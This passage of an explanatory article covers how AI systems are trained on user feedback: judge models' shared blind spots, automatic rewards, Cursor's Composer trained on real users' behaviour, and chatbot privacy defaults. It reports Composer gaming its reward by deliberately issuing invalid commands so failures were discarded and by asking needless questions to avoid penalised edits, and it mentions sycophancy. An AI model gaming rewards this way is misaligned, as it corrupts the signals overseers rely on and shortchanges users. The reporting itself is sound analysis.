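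AI judges can also share weaknesses with the models they assess. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of Qwen3-8B's answers in which only one had fixed a planted error. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the error itself without help, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. Some errors may be harder for any reader to notice, so this doesn't prove that AI models share special blind spots. Either way, a developer that uses similar models to write and judge answers may miss the errors it most needs to find, which are those the models can't fix without help.

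People aren't a perfect standard either. The researchers gave up on having people compare the rewritten answers because they were too long and specialised. Still, in a smaller test, telling the models only that an answer was wrong raised the share they fixed by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10.3 for Qwen3-8B. A user who types "wrong" may therefore give the model useful information it can't work out alone.

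### Rewards a computer can check

Some tasks need no human judge because a program can check the result. It can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run tests on code, then give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. People still have to write the problems and tests, but the developer can use each one many times.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor mainly trains its coding agent, Composer, in simulated programming environments, and that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. *UserRL* (2025) uses AI models to play the users and reports that the trained systems also worked with real people in some tests. However, any error in the simulated users can carry over into training.

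An automatic reward also covers only what the program measures. A model rewarded for simple code, for example, may split it into functions that are far too small to get a better score. A program that checks whether code passes its tests doesn't measure whether the user wanted the feature. Developers still need people to give feedback on unstated wishes, matters of taste and disputed values, and to check whether the automatic scores reward the right things.

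### When behaviour rewards the wrong thing

By March 2026, Cursor was also training Composer on real users' behaviour, with a new version as often as every five hours. It tracked whether the agent's edits stayed in the code and whether users sent dissatisfied follow-ups. In a test against the previous version, retained edits rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The training therefore encouraged Composer to ask users more questions, even though it was meant to learn without asking them anything. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer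 edits and changed the reward.

Even sincere praise can be a bad training signal. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because some users praised the chatbot for answering harmful requests it should have refused. ChatGPT's sycophancy in 2025 may have had a similar cause, since users can like an answer that doesn't help them. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a system that learns from their messages, and that the researchers' own method can't distinguish honest feedback from manipulation.

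### Consent without a question

When a company asks for a rating, users know that it wants their judgement. Implicit feedback avoids interrupting them with a request, but they may not know that correcting a chatbot or accepting a line of code can provide training data.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to use people's chats for training by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Anthropic switched to this default in 2025 (Stanford, 2025). Four of the six also appeared to include children's chats. The companies often spread their rules across several documents, at least six in OpenAI's case. Few people read privacy policies, so continuing to use a chatbot is weak evidence that someone has agreed to train it. But the study didn't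 survey users, so it can't show how many know their chats may be used this way.

Coding tools now have similar defaults. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that, from 24 April, it may train on the suggestions that individual users of its Copilot assistant accept or modify, along with the surrounding code, unless they opt out. GitHub exempts its business plans. It doesn't train on stored private code, but it may use the parts that Copilot processes while someone is working.

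These exemptions also affect what a model learns. If programmers at companies are exempt and privacy-conscious users opt out, the remaining data may overrepresent hobbyists and people who never open the settings. Implicit feedback can therefore have nonresponse bias even though nobody has refused a request.

A company could reduce the consent problem by explaining the practice once, in plain words, and letting people choose before it collects anything. That would interrupt each person once instead of once per judgement. Jin and colleagues expect users to give more written feedback if they know that models learn from it, though they didn't test this. Some users would presumably say no, and the company would lose their data.
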